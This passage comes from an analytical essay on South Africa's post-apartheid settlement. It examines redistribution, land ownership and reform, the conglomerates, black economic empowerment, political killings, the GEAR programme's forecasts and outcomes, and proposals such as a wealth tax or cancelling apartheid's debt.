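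Taxes redistributed less than spending did. Company and income taxes took more from the rich, but the poor paid more in value-added tax and municipal charges. Taxes on the poorest half rose from 40 to more than 70 percent of their income before grants, and they paid much of that tax out of the grants. A capital gains tax and a national minimum wage, both proposed by MERG, became law with little controversy in 2001 and 2019.

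Whites paid 67 percent of all taxes in 1993 and 43 percent in 2019. Most of the difference was made up by the richest tenth of black South Africans, whose share rose from 10 to 28 percent. In 1993 this group received about as much from the state as it paid, but by 2019 it paid more than it received, by an amount equal to 6.5 percent of national income. Redistribution from white to black South Africans stayed at 12 to 13 percent of national income throughout, while redistribution from richer to poorer black South Africans grew. That growth would be unexpected if the settlement had been an elite pact.

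Much of this new class of taxpayers works for the state. White officials held nearly all senior civil service posts in 1994, but Africans held a large majority of them within about twenty years, despite the interim constitution's job guarantees. Teachers, nurses and police officers also gained as the government ended racial pay scales and merged apartheid's separate administrations. Change was slower in companies. The government's employment equity commission found in the mid-2020s that whites still held about six in ten top management jobs across the economy.

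Leibbrandt and colleagues found that up to 2008 grants had barely changed the level of inequality but had been crucial in reducing poverty among the poorest households. According to Stats SA's *Poverty Trends in South Africa* (2025), the share of people living on less than 1,300 rand a month, in 2023 prices, fell significantly between 2006 and 2023.

### Land

According to the South African government's *Land Audit Report* (2017), whites owned 72 percent of the farmland registered to individuals, Coloured people 15 percent, Indians 5 percent and Africans 4 percent. The 72 percent is the figure that South Africans quote most often, as the white share of all farmland. Officials matched title deeds from 2015 to identity numbers and census records, and where that failed they guessed the owner's race from the name.

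Individuals, however, own only 37 million of the 94 million hectares of private land. Trusts own 29 million, companies 23 million and community organisations 3.5 million. The officials did not classify these owners by race. White farming families certainly own many of the trusts and companies, but others have black owners, like the trust that holds President Ramaphosa's game farm, Phala Phala. Walker (2025), in *Land ownership in South Africa*, complains that journalists overlook these distinctions. In February 2025 Reuters reported that black people owned only 4 percent of all private land, but that figure covers only the African share of farms in individual names.

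Walker, a sociologist at Stellenbosch, estimates that individual farmers, nearly all of them white, owned about 51 percent of South Africa's total land area in 1993. By 2015 white individuals owned about 22 percent. Most of this decline probably reflects changes in the legal form of ownership rather than transfers to other people. When a farmer puts the family farm into a trust, the land is counted under trusts instead of individuals, though the same farmer still farms it.

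Private titles also leave out the former homelands, where the state owns most of the land or holds it in trust, and millions of black South Africans live without a deed they could sell or borrow against. Hectares also don't measure value. Two fifths of individually owned farmland is in the Northern Cape, much of it semi-desert. Towns cover about 3 percent of the country but hold two thirds of its people and most of its property wealth. Whites own 49 percent of the individually owned land in towns, measured by area.

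Estimates of how much farmland has changed hands since 1994 range from 11 to 25 percent. In August 2024 officials told Parliament that land reform had moved 9.2 million hectares, which Walker puts at 11 percent of the commercial farmland of 1994. The agricultural economists Sihlobo and Kirsten, in *Progress of Land Reform in South Africa*, reach 24.9 percent, a figure Ramaphosa used at an ANC meeting in December 2025. They start from 77.6 million hectares of white-owned farmland and add up:

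- 7.55 million hectares that the government helped black buyers to acquire;
- 4 million that it returned to communities that had lost their land to racial laws;
- 2.68 million for which such communities took money instead;
- 2.54 million that the state bought and leases to black farmers;
- 1.9 million that black buyers bought on the open market;
- 0.63 million that public bodies bought for other uses.

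They say only that the land has been "restored, redistributed to black South Africans or moved away to state ownership". The total therefore includes cash settlements, which gave families no land, and state-owned land, which tenants may use but don't own. Without these, it is 13.5 million hectares, or about 17 percent. Even that may be too high, because their figure for government-assisted purchases is over two million hectares higher than the one officials gave Parliament for the whole redistribution programme. On any of these counts, the government missed the 30 percent target it set in the 1990s. According to The Presidency, it now plans to allocate 200,000 hectares between 2024 and 2029, about a quarter of one percent of the land in question.

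For years the government bought land only from owners who wanted to sell, at market prices or above, though the constitution's property clause did not require this. For *Why South Africa's land reform has fallen short*, Dyzenhaus (2026) asked white farmers why they had sold. In the Free State, ten farmers whose land bordered black towns said they feared livestock theft. They sold the exposed land to the state for a good price and moved further into the countryside, leaving the black farmers who replaced them to deal with the theft. In KwaZulu-Natal, some farmers sold the part of the farm where their black labour tenants kept cattle. This separated the tenants' herds from the farmers' own and left the former tenants on plots too small for commercial farming.

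Dyzenhaus draws on about two dozen interviews, enough to show how owners turned the programme to their advantage but not how often. Still, his explanation fits the slow progress well, because a programme that depends on willing sellers gets the land that owners least want to keep.

Land reform beneficiaries often ended up with weak rights to their land. Hall and Kepe (2026), in *What happens on land reform farms in South Africa*, followed ten projects in the Eastern Cape. None of the beneficiaries had a valid lease at the first visit, and more than a decade later only four projects had secure rights. On some farms a business partner had taken over. On others the workers had lost their jobs and stayed on without an income. Hall and Kepe conclude that much of what they saw was an expansion of insecure state tenancy rather than land reform.

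### The conglomerates

At the start of the 1990s, Anglo American controlled companies worth more than 40 percent of the Johannesburg stock exchange. The Oppenheimer family owned less than a tenth of Anglo's own shares. Groups like this were built as pyramids. For example, a family that owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of a mine, controls the mine with only 26 percent of the capital. Exchange controls had encouraged the mining houses to expand within South Africa by making it hard to invest their profits abroad. Sanctions also helped them expand, because foreign firms that left the country had to sell their businesses there.

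These empires no longer exist in that form. Gencor, the mining group in Sanlam's orbit, began breaking itself up in 1993 and used its cash to buy Billiton, Shell's metals business. Billiton listed in London in 1997 and merged with the Australian company BHP in 2001. Anglo sold or spun off most of its industrial businesses and moved its main listing to London in 1999, the same year as South African Breweries and the insurer Old Mutual. Foreign companies later bought South African Breweries and the technology firm Dimension Data. Old Mutual moved its main listing back to Johannesburg in 2018, and Anglo spun off its South African platinum mines in 2025.

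Some owners moved assets into foreign companies before the settlement. Rembrandt moved its foreign tobacco and luxury brands into a Swiss company, Richemont, in 1988, while the ANC was still banned.

The break-up can support either side of the argument. The conglomerates lost the hold over the domestic economy that Terreblanche described, and by the end of the 1990s Anglo controlled only about a fifth of the exchange. But their shareholders lost nothing, because they exchanged a dominant position in one middle-sized economy, where a future government might tax or nationalise their holdings, for shares in global companies that it could not reach. If the aim was to protect fortunes made under apartheid, this did so better than any clause in the constitution.

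As the old groups shrank, foreign investors and pension funds took their place. A stock exchange analysis put foreign ownership of its hundred largest companies at 39 percent at the end of 2013. The biggest investor is now the Public Investment Corporation, a state-owned manager of pensions for government employees, most of whom are black. It holds more than a tenth of the market. The officials whose pensions Slovo wanted to guarantee in 1992 thus belong to a fund that has become one of the main owners of South African capital, though they have no say in how it votes its shares.

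How much of the stock exchange is black-owned depends on the definition of ownership. President Jacob Zuma cited 3 percent in 2015 and 10 percent in 2017, both for direct ownership only. The exchange's own analysis also found that black South Africans held about 10 percent directly, mostly through empowerment deals. They held another 13 percent through pension funds, insurance policies and similar investments, for a total of 23 percent. Whites owned 22 percent on the same basis, and the rest belonged to foreigners or to shareholders whom the analysts did not trace. The official empowerment codes produce higher figures because they allow companies to exclude their foreign operations and some of the shares that pension funds hold.

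The 23 percent figure is the most useful for showing who benefits from company profits, although many more people share it than share the white 22 percent. Direct ownership matters more for showing who can appoint a board or close a factory. A nurse with a pension, for example, owns a small part of Anglo American, but the company does not have to consult her on such decisions.

### Black economic empowerment

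Sanlam's sale of Metropolitan Life to New African Investments set the pattern for the first wave of empowerment deals. In 1996 Anglo sold control of Johnnic, an industrial and media group, to a consortium of black businesspeople and trade unions, and Cyril Ramaphosa became its chairman. Soon afterwards Anglo sold the mining house JCI to a group led by Mzi Khumalo, a former Robben Island political prisoner.

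The buyers had very little capital, so they usually set up a company that borrowed the price of the shares and pledged the shares as security. This worked as long as dividends and share price gains exceeded the interest. In 1998 a crisis in emerging markets pushed South African lending rates above 25 percent while share prices fell, and many consortia had to hand their shares over to the lenders. Much of the gain that critics describe as a pay-off therefore never reached the buyers.

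The government then wrote empowerment into law. A 2002 act ended private ownership of mineral rights and made the state their custodian. Mining companies had to apply to convert their existing rights, and an industry charter set a target of 26 percent black ownership within ten years. These measures fell well short of what the Freedom Charter called for, but they interfered with property much more than anyone would expect from a government that had secretly promised to leave the mining houses alone. The Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act followed in 2003. Under its codes, companies earn points for black ownership and management, for training, and for buying from black suppliers. A company with a low score isn't breaking the law, but it will struggle to win state contracts or to sell to firms that want such contracts.

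A few people became very rich from these policies. Patrice Motsepe, who started by taking over worn-out gold shafts from Anglo's gold company, became the country's first black dollar billionaire. Ramaphosa and Tokyo Sexwale, another senior ANC figure, built large investment groups. Later deals brought in more people, with mixed results. The black investors who bought into the television company MultiChoice in 2006 did very well, but a share scheme that the fuel and chemicals company Sasol launched in 2008 had almost nothing left for its members when it ended ten years later.

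Nobody has worked out how much of the rise in black incomes is due to BEE. Czajka and Gethin leave open whether the black elite grew because apartheid's barriers came down or because policies favoured it. Ownership deals alone cannot explain the growth, because the richest tenth of the black population is about five million people, far more than ever had a share in a mine, and most of them live on salaries.

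David Masondo, a member of the ANC's national executive, agrees with much of the critics' case in *Post-1994 BEE and a class-based social democratic project* (Masondo, 2026). He argues that BEE encouraged black businesspeople to buy into existing white companies, or to resell goods to the government at a mark-up, instead of producing anything. As a result, he says, South Africa failed to develop the kind of industrial business class that South Korea and Sweden had. Black owners did better, but mineworkers won their improvements through their own struggles, and the townships and former homelands stayed poor. He wants the state to base help on people's assets, income, job security and access to services rather than on race.

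The Democratic Alliance, which joined the ANC in government in 2024, has also proposed replacing BEE with a policy based on need. Masondo rejects the conservative version of this argument and accuses white conservatives of using the failures of BEE to discredit redress altogether and to defend privileges that date from colonial times.

A test based on poverty would still mostly help black people. According to Stats SA, 45 percent of black-headed households are in the poorest two fifths, compared with about 5 percent of white-headed ones. But such a test would not help a black engineer passed over for promotion or change the racial make-up of boardrooms. Class-based help better addresses Terreblanche's complaint about mass poverty, while the ownership rules more directly address his complaint that a white elite still runs the economy.

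### Continuity and its causes

Wealth in South Africa is still extremely concentrated, with almost no change since the end of apartheid. The average white person still has a high standard of living, and white people still own most commercial farmland. But white people no longer have a monopoly on high incomes, and a few family-controlled groups no longer dominate the stock exchange. "White and corporate dominance" fairly describes farming and private-sector management, but not the civil service. The stock exchange is more accurately described as dominated by foreign and institutional investors.

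None of this explains why the continuity occurred. Leibbrandt, Woolard and Woolard point out that South Africa's racial income gaps are older than apartheid and come from a very long pattern of development. The gaps had also begun to narrow before the 1994 election, with the white-to-black income ratio falling by about 30 percent between 1987 and 1993 in Czajka and Gethin's series. Czajka and Gethin also note that the racial wealth gap in the United States took about a century and a half after the Civil War to shrink by as much as South Africa's did in 26 years. Families can pass down fortunes for generations without a pact, so a pact is not needed to explain why South African families did.

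The changes in policy are better evidence about the settlement than the continuity. Public spending fell from 37 percent of national income in 1993 to about 32 percent in the early 2000s, then rose to 43 percent by 2019, although Terreblanche wrote that the compromise had "fixed" taxation and expenditure. The constitution was the same throughout the rise and fall, and the same party governed for most of that time. If there were private promises to keep the state small, they had stopped limiting spending by about 2005. They could still have done lasting damage by then, since the companies had moved to London and the first decade of democracy was over.

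## Did the settlement bring peace and growth, and was a fairer one possible?

Defenders of the settlement accept much of this continuity as necessary for peace and renewed economic growth. South Africa got both, at least for a while. Political killings fell by more than three quarters between the election campaign and 1995, and income per head, which had shrunk for a decade, rose until 2008. But the settlement both gave black South Africans the vote and left property with its owners, and the vote may account for most of the benefit. If so, the ANC could have conceded less on the economy and still had peace.

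### Killings before and after the election

The years of negotiation were the deadliest of the conflict. The table gives rounded counts of political deaths from the two main monitors, the South African Institute of Race Relations and the Human Rights Committee, which was close to the anti-apartheid movement.

| Year | Institute of Race Relations | Human Rights Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 660 | |
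| 1988 | 1,150 | |
| 1989 | 1,400 | |
| 1990 | 3,700 | |
| 1991 | 2,700 | |
| 1992 | 3,350 | |
| 1993 | 3,800 | 4,360 |
| 1994 | 2,400 | 2,690 |
| 1995 | 1,040 | 1,200 |
| 1996 | 680 | 1,000 |
| 1997 | 470 | over 1,200 |
| 1998 | 360 | |

For comparison, the township revolt of the mid-1980s killed 992 people between February 1984 and December 1985, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. violence death toll put at nearly 1000*. In the middle of the talks, the committee counted 3,190, 3,039 and 3,096 deaths in three successive July-to-June years, according to *Last kicks of a dying horse July 1992* (Coleman, 1998). Nearly all the dead lived in black townships. White civilians made up about 1 percent of the casualties even in the third year, the first in which the committee recorded political attacks on them. Defenders of the settlement are right that ordinary black people would have been the ones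 to suffer in a longer struggle.

Coleman's *A Crime Against Humanity* reports that monthly deaths from violence jumped from 267 to 605 when the parties announced the election date in July 1993, and averaged 461 until the vote. They fell from 487 in April 1994 to 195 in May, then averaged 100 a month in 1995 and 83 in 1996. Excluding killings by rival minibus taxi operators, cattle thieves and feuding mineworkers, the monthly average fell by more than 90 percent, from 452 before the election to 42 in 1996. By then most of the remaining deaths were in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, where the ANC and Inkatha reached a formal agreement in May 1996.

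Bruce (2013), in *A provincial concern?*, puts political deaths from May 1994 into 1996 at only about 220, which looks like a mistake. The committee's narrower monthly averages for those years (106, 75 and 42) add up to 223, so Bruce seems to have mistaken monthly averages for totals. The correct total is about 2,250.

The decline continued. The institute counted 204 political killings in the first seven months of 1999, according to the U.S. Department of State (2000). *SA still tainted by rights abuses* (Mutume, 2001) reports an estimated 166 for all of 2000. Since then most political killings have been assassinations of local politicians, often by rivals in their own party. Bruce found at least 107 in KwaZulu-Natal between 2003 and 2013, more than half of them from 2011 onwards. War between organised groups has almost disappeared. UCDP, a conflict database at Uppsala University, recorded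 17 deaths from fighting between such groups in 2025, most of them in a feud between two taxi associations.

South Africa is still a violent country. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices for 2016*, police recorded more than 20,000 homicides in the year to March 2016. That is nearly five times the committee's count of political deaths in 1993. But the murder rate was already very high in 1994, and it fell by about half by 2011 before rising again, so crime is poor evidence against the settlement. Residents without decent services often burn council buildings or councillors' homes in protest, usually without loss of life. But in July 2021 more than 350 people died in the riots and looting that followed Jacob Zuma's imprisonment.

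The Marikana shootings of August 2012 fit the critics' case better than any of this. Bruce leaves them out of his count because the miners were striking for higher pay, not competing for office. But the police who killed 34 miners worked for an ANC government, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who sat on the board of the mine's owner, Lonmin, had urged ministers to act against the strikers. A commission of inquiry later cleared him of responsibility for the deaths.

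### What stopped the war

Almost none of the groups responsible for the killings were fighting over economic policy. The committee put 92 percent of the deaths in a broad category that included clashes between residents, vigilante attacks and revenge. It blamed security forces acting openly for under 6 percent, hit squads for about 2 percent and the white right for less than 1 percent. The U.S. Department of State (1995) attributed the largest number of killings in 1994 to supporters of the ANC and Inkatha, although a judicial inquiry had found evidence that senior policemen were secretly arming Inkatha.

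Inkatha wanted strong provinces and a secure position for the Zulu king. It joined the election a week before the vote, after the other parties promised to recognise the monarchy in the constitution. Constand Viljoen, a retired general with a following among armed Afrikaners, took part in return for a promise that a council would study the idea of an Afrikaner homeland. The State Department linked the fall in deaths to Inkatha's decision to take part and to the election.

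The timing also counts against the idea that economic concessions brought peace. By April 1992 the ANC had largely stopped talking about nationalisation, yet as many people died in the year from July 1992 as in the year before. In December 1993 the ANC approved the letter to the IMF and dropped MERG's plan, and 1,631 people died in the next four months. GEAR came two years after deaths fell steeply.

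One economic concession may have helped bring peace. Just before the election, the KwaZulu homeland's assembly passed an act placing nearly three million hectares in a trust controlled by the Zulu king. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that this was part of the deal that brought Inkatha into the election. But the concession went to a black traditional ruler and did not reduce the state's power to tax mines or banks.

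Death counts can't fully show whether the settlement brought peace, because they don't capture a coup it may have prevented. Even so, fear of a coup explains the job guarantees but not the deficit targets.

Some researchers think violence won the economic concessions. In a chapter summarised in Greenstein (2003), *The role of political violence in South Africa's democratisation*, David Everatt found that killings around Johannesburg surged at key moments in the talks. He concluded that parts of the security forces had encouraged the killings, which weakened the ANC and helped to get its socialist aims dropped. The surges are well documented, and the committee saw them too, but the claim that they helped to change the ANC's economic aims is weaker. An exhausted movement may well concede more, but the ANC publicly cited investors' concerns as its reason for dropping nationalisation, and Marais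 argues in the same volume that the violence at most deepened existing divisions.

### The economy before and after 1994

The economic record has three parts. The table gives approximate figures from the official series, and arrows show the change from the start of a period to its end.

| | 1984–1993 | 1994–2008 | 2009–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head, average yearly change | −1% | +2% | slightly below zero |
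| Fixed investment, share of national income | 24% → 15% | 15% → 22% | 22% → 15% |
| Consumer prices, average yearly rise | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Government debt, share of national income | 30% → 45% | 48% → 27% | 27% → 76% |
| Unemployment, official definition | no reliable figure | 20% → 23%, with a peak near 30% | 23% → 32% |

The settlement's defenders can reasonably cite the middle column in its favor, except on unemployment. The last apartheid governments left high inflation, rising debt and collapsing investment, and all three improved under the ANC. Critics can cite the last column, since South Africans are now no richer on average than in 2008 and about a third of the workforce has no job. Both periods had the same property clause and the same independent central bank, so the settlement's economic terms alone can't explain the whole record.

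The end of sanctions helped the economy in the 1990s by reopening export markets and foreign lending. This benefit came from the political half of the bargain, since foreign governments had imposed sanctions because black South Africans could not vote. Almost any settlement that gave them the vote would have ended the sanctions.

The boom in metal prices between about 2001 and 2008 helped too, but South Africa made poor use of it. Levy, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *South Africa: When Strong Institutions and Massive Inequalities Collide*, report that the country's mining industry shrank by 1 percent a year during the boom, while its closest competitors grew by an average of 5 percent. They partly blame the new mineral rights law, which gave ministers wide discretion over which black empowerment deals were good enough. The boom therefore raised incomes through higher prices, foreign money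 and tax revenue rather than through higher mining output.

Electricity ran short just as the boom ended. In the late 1990s the government had refused to let Eskom, the state power company, build new plants, and rolling blackouts began in earnest in early 2008. When Eskom did order boilers for a huge new plant, Medupi, it gave the contract to a joint venture between Hitachi and the ANC's own investment company. Power cuts continued on and off for more than fifteen years. Under Zuma, well-connected people looted Eskom and other state companies. The settlement did not require the ANC to delay building power stations or to award contracts to its own company.

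### What GEAR promised and delivered

GEAR is a narrower test of the economic terms, because its designers published yearly forecasts. *High Productivity Now* (Nattrass 2001) compares these with the outcomes. Each cell shows the forecast, then the outcome, in percent.

| | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 3.5, 4.2 | 2.9, 2.5 | 3.8, 0.6 | 4.9, 1.2 |
| Growth of private investment | 9.3, 6.1 | 9.1, 4.7 | 9.3, −2.9 | 13.9, −4.4 |
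| Growth of formal jobs outside farming | 1.3, −0.7 | 3.0, −1.7 | 2.7, −3.7 | 3.5, −3.2 |
| Central bank's interest rate, after inflation | 7, 8.8 | 5, 7.4 | 4, 8.1 | 3, 7.3 |
| Budget deficit, share of national income | 5.1, 4.9 | 4.0, 4.6 | 3.5, 3.3 | 3.0, 2.6 |

Private investment should have grown by almost half over the four years, but it grew by about 3 percent. Formal employment should have risen by 11 percent, but it fell by 9 percent. Household surveys showed a slight rise in total employment between 1996 and 1998, but the increase came from farm work, domestic service and odd jobs, and the number of people looking for work grew faster. The government met its deficit and inflation targets.

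GEAR's theory was that a smaller deficit would reassure investors, who would then spend more than the government had cut. Nattrass points out that studies of investment generally find a stronger effect in the opposite direction, because spending cuts reduce sales and firms build factories when their sales are rising. Economists on the left and the right had warned of this. Adelzadeh (1996) also notes that the plan was presented as having the support of four economic models but reported results from only one.

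In Euromoney's *Manuel takes the long view*, the finance minister called GEAR "unassailable" as a framework and said events abroad had put its growth and jobs targets out of reach. The Asian financial crisis did hurt South Africa in 1998. But private investment and jobs were already well below forecast in 1996 and 1997, and Weeks concluded that unfavourable conditions abroad could not explain the failure. Mahadea (1998) put more weight on labour regulation, taxes, low savings and crime. Nattrass agrees in part, because the government passed labour laws that raised the cost of hiring even though GEAR had called for more flexibility.

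Thabo Mbeki has blamed business, writing that the government had believed it had a compact with companies and unions, which never materialised (DispatchLIVE, *Mbeki blames business for poor transformation*, 2016). GEAR had projected 6 percent growth and 400,000 new jobs a year by 2000. Either companies failed to invest under a compact for which the government had delivered low deficits, or there was no compact and ministers had relied on a guess about investor sentiment to develop the country.

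The best defence of GEAR is that its cuts made room for more welfare spending in the following decade. By 1997 interest on the government's debt cost R40 billion a year, twice the health budget. As the debt shrank relative to the economy, interest took a smaller share of the budget, and the government could expand the child support grant from 3 million children in 2003 to more than 10 million by 2010. This helped the poor, but it came late, and the cuts eliminated jobs that a slower programme might have saved.

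### Strong institutions in an unequal country

Levy, Hirsch and colleagues give the most developed account of why the good years ended. Hirsch is not neutral, since he complained about MERG's plan in 1993 and later worked on GEAR and in Mbeki's presidency. But the account is fairly critical of the governments he served.

They describe the settlement as four bargains:

1. White business kept its property and the protection of the law, and agreed to bring in black owners.
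2. The ANC's leaders agreed to settle their rivalries inside the party and the state.
3. The new black middle class got protection, and people just below it got a promise that they could rise.
4. The poorest got a promise of services and grants.

The ANC largely kept the fourth promise into the 2010s. The third was the hardest to keep because South Africa has so few people with middle incomes. In Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Turkey in the early 2000s, someone 35 percent of the way down the income distribution earned about 50 percent as much as someone 15 percent of the way down. In South Africa, they earned under 30 percent as much. The number of black people with at least a middle-class income rose from 3.9 million in 1995 to 7.5 million in 2010, but most of the population remained far below that level.

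One explanation for why South Africans tolerated inequality in the 1990s uses an analogy from the economist Albert Hirschman. A driver stuck in a tunnel feels better when the next lane starts to move, because it suggests that his own lane will soon move. If it never does, he becomes furious. On this account, South Africans were patient because they expected their turn to come. When it didn't, politicians could exploit their anger, and rivals inside the ANC fought harder over state jobs and contracts. This damaged the courts, agencies and state companies that investors relied on, growth slowed, and there was even less to share.

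In 1996 the World Bank's index of government effectiveness placed South Africa in the 83rd percentile worldwide, level with France and Italy. Levy, Hirsch and colleagues find that the decline since then was steady and modest, with no sudden drop under Zuma, although they suspect the index misses much of the harm he did.

The timing of Zuma's rise does not fit their theory well. He defeated Mbeki for the ANC leadership in December 2007, by 2,329 votes to 1,505, when the economy was growing at about 5 percent a year and other people were getting ahead as fast as they ever had. His victory looks more like the result of a quarrel among party delegates than of anger among people left behind. They also concede that Zuma could have used his popularity with the poor to renegotiate the social contract instead of looting the state, so inequality did not make the decline inevitable.

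Still, their account is a serious problem for anyone who defends the settlement by its results. Defenders usually treat continued inequality as a drawback and strong institutions as a benefit. If inequality weakens those institutions, then some of the growth and stability of the first fifteen years came from an arrangement that reduced both in the next fifteen.

### More public investment

Any more generous policy had to deal with a shortage of foreign currency. When the ANC was preparing to govern, South Africa's reserves covered about three weeks of imports. Owners who expect losses sell rand for dollars. Exchange controls slow them down, but exporters can delay bringing earnings home and importers can pay bills early. The central bank then has to spend its reserves, let the rand fall or raise interest rates. A weaker rand makes imports more expensive, while higher rates discourage firms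 from investing and raise the cost of government debt.

MERG's economists expected public investment to lift growth to about 5 percent and create some 300,000 jobs a year by the early 2000s. But building clinics and power lines requires imported machinery long before it produces any exports, so the main danger in the plan was that it would drain the country's foreign reserves. Business and the financial press opposed the plan, and some of the ANC's own economists also worried about reserves. Carrying it out in full in 1994 could have forced the new government to ask the IMF for help on much worse terms.

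A smaller version would have been safer two years later. Nattrass (1996) describes a debate in which the unions and the International Labour Organization wanted growth led by higher wages and demand, while business and GEAR called for restraint. The government could have compromised by holding the deficit at its 1997 level of 4.6 percent instead of cutting it to 2.6 percent by 1999. It would then have had about R16 billion more to spend in 1999, close to the whole health budget of 1997. Debt would have fallen more slowly, and the currency crisis of 1998 might have hurt more, but the stricter policy did not prevent that crisis or bring down interest rates.

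### Taxing wealth

In October 1991, before the ANC took office, a commission on land at one of its conferences proposed a wealth tax to compensate owners whose farms the state would expropriate (Klug 2024, *Redistributive Justice, Transformational Taxes and the Legacies of Apartheid*). The government at the time and the establishment press loudly rejected the proposal.

Terreblanche took a detailed version of the wealth tax to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in November 1997. People with net assets of more than R2 million would pay 0.5 percent a year for 10 to 20 years. Business groups rejected it within a day, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Business rejects wealth tax* (1997), and the SABC's *Special Report Transcript Episode 74* records that the Afrikaner business chamber had argued against it at the hearing. The Democratic Party, which Terreblanche had helped found, called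 it absurd and said it would punish people for being wealthy, according to SAPA's *Apartheid wealth tax proposal absurd* (1997).

There seems to be no official estimate of its yield, but a rough one is possible. Suppose household wealth was a little over twice national income, and people above Terreblanche's threshold owned two fifths of that wealth. Full collection would then have raised about 0.4 percent of national income, or R3 billion a year. This would have taken less than a tenth of anyone's fortune and equalled well under a tenth of the government's interest bill. One year's revenue would also have covered the commission's whole proposed reparations scheme, which Hamber (1999) puts at R477 million a year for six years, for about 22,000 victims. The government eventually gave each victim a single payment of R30,000.

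Capital flight is a weak objection to a tax this small. Over 20 years it would have taken only about a tenth of a fortune that earned nothing. South Africans still needed permission to move large sums abroad in 1997, and the new government had already collected a transition levy in 1994, a one-off 5 percent on incomes above R50,000, without a run on the currency. The difficulty of administering the tax is a better objection. Someone has to value every house, farm and private company each year, and an official tax committee later concluded that an annual wealth tax would add little to existing taxes and be hard to run.

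A one-off levy avoids much of that trouble because owners can't escape a tax on what they held on a past date. West Germany charged 50 percent on surviving property as it stood in June 1948 and let owners pay over thirty years. According to Klug, the levy raised 42 billion marks, equal to 60 percent of national income in 1952, and paid for housing and compensation for people ruined by the war. Japan taxed its richest families at up to 90 percent. These cases show that an economy can recover while owners pay a very large levy. But both countries had lost a war and were occupied by foreign armies, and their rich could not bargain. Slovo argued for compromise in South Africa because its rulers had not been defeated.

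Stephen Mulholland, a business columnist and former editor of the Financial Mail, suggested a much smaller, one-time levy of 1 percent of the market value of every company on the Johannesburg exchange. It would have raised R14 billion, and he thought that "the market would hardly notice it", according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*. Companies could have paid in shares, which would have put no pressure on the reserves. At the housing subsidy of the late 1990s, about R16,000 a home, the money would have paid for nearly 900,000 houses. The democratic state built about 1.5 million in its first nine years. Pension funds would have borne part of the cost, and investors might have feared a second levy.

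Business chose voluntary giving instead. By 2003 its trust had received about R800 million, or 6 percent of what Mulholland's levy would have raised, according to the Mail & Guardian's *TRC wants wealth tax for apartheid victims* (2003). The Truth and Reconciliation Commission called that amount "paltry" and repeated its call for a wealth tax or a levy. Mbeki had been in office for nearly four years and had a majority large enough to pass either, but he told Parliament that April that the government would impose neither.

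### Refusing apartheid's debt

In October 1997 the Apartheid Debt Co-ordinating Committee, a campaign group, asked the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to support cancelling the apartheid government's debts. The group relied on the doctrine of "odious debt", under which a people need not repay what a dictator borrowed against their interests. The government owed R250 billion in 1994 and R300 billion by 1997.

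The moral argument for cancelling the debt is strong, but the list of creditors makes cancellation much less attractive. By the campaign's own figures in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, the fund that invests civil servants' pensions held 40 percent of the debt. Banks, insurers, companies and wealthy people held half, and foreigners only about 5 percent. Cancelling all of it would have broken the promise that had kept officials loyal, and might have bankrupted some of the banks where black workers kept their savings.

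Defaulting would also have saved less than it seems. The government paid R40 billion in interest in 1997, but it was borrowing more than R30 billion a year to cover its deficit. After a default it would have found few lenders, so it would have gained less than R10 billion in the first year, before the cost of rescuing banks and pensioners. The commission reported similar warnings about banks, pensioners and future borrowing, and asked for a careful study of the costs and benefits.

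The $25 billion of apartheid debt that Kasrils complains about was the foreign debt of the whole country. The government's foreign borrowing came to only about $3 billion in 1997, if the campaign's percentages are right, so companies, banks and state corporations must have owed most of the rest. Refusing to pay would have put their trade credit at risk when the country had almost no reserves. Petersen never got to explain why default was impossible, but these figures explain much of the reason.

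The unions later suggested a milder option, which was to pay more of the civil service pensions out of current taxes, as many countries do. The old government had borrowed heavily in its last years to build up the pension fund, so that the fund's investments could cover all future pensions. Relying more on taxes would have let the ANC government owe less without defaulting, though it would have left the state with fewer assets to meet later pension bills.

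### Land and tariffs

Land is the asset least exposed to capital flight because it can't be moved abroad. The ANC's land commission wanted expropriation with compensation, and in 1993 even the World Bank suggested transferring 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years. Organised farmers opposed expropriation, and the banks that had lent against their farms stood to lose if land prices collapsed. After 2000, Zimbabwe seized farms without paying for the land. This helped wreck the country's exports and banks, although reckless public spending also contributed.

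South Africa could have done much more without going that far. Land reform seldom received as much as 1 percent of the state budget, and the constitution let judges set compensation below market value. Doubling such a small budget would hardly have alarmed currency investors. More money alone would not have been enough, because many of the farms the state transferred failed for lack of secure leases and support. But a government could have worked on those problems at the same time, and investors had no reason to object to secure leases.

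Slower tariff cuts, which the clothing unions and MERG both wanted, would have been easier still. The government cut clothing tariffs over eight years, although trade rules allowed twelve, because it hoped competition would make factories more efficient. Slower cuts would have cost the budget nothing and protected the reserves by reducing spending on imports. Shoppers would have paid more for clothes, and some inefficient factories would have survived longer.

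It is uncertain how many jobs this would have saved. Nattrass reports that rising imports cost many jobs in industries that employ many unskilled workers. South Korea and Taiwan had protected their industries for years, but made protection conditional on export success. South Africa started much later, after China, Indonesia and Bangladesh had moved into cheap manufacturing. Four more years of protection would therefore probably have delayed most of the job losses without preventing them.

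### How much room there was

Before the election, the ANC had little freedom to propose policies that would frighten lenders. A promise to default, or to start borrowing heavily at once, could have emptied the country's foreign reserves within weeks and started the new government's term with a currency collapse. The ANC had more freedom on matters that did not affect the reserves, including tariffs, land and the wording of the Reserve Bank's independence.

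By 1997 the danger of war had mostly passed and lenders had returned. Cutting the deficit more slowly and adopting Terreblanche's tax would together have given the government about R19 billion more in 1999, or 2.4 percent of national income. That would have been about R75 a month for each person in the poorer half of the population, when the new child grant paid R100 for each eligible child. This would have been fairer on nearly any theory of fairness, and nothing in the record suggests that it would have led to a breakdown.

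There was a limit to what investors would accept. In July 2002, a draft charter that called for 51 percent black ownership of the mines leaked to the press. Mining shares fell sharply, and within months ministers had settled for 26 percent. That was still a large transfer by 1994 standards, and the mining houses stayed in business. But the capital gains tax of 2001 and the growth in public spending after 2005 caused no comparable alarm, which suggests that in the 1990s the ANC stopped well short of what investors would have tolerated.

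None of these safer measures would have changed who owned most of the economy. Only something like the German levy could have done that, and it would have needed either a defeated elite or one that agreed to pay.

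## Why a group can keep its wealth after losing power

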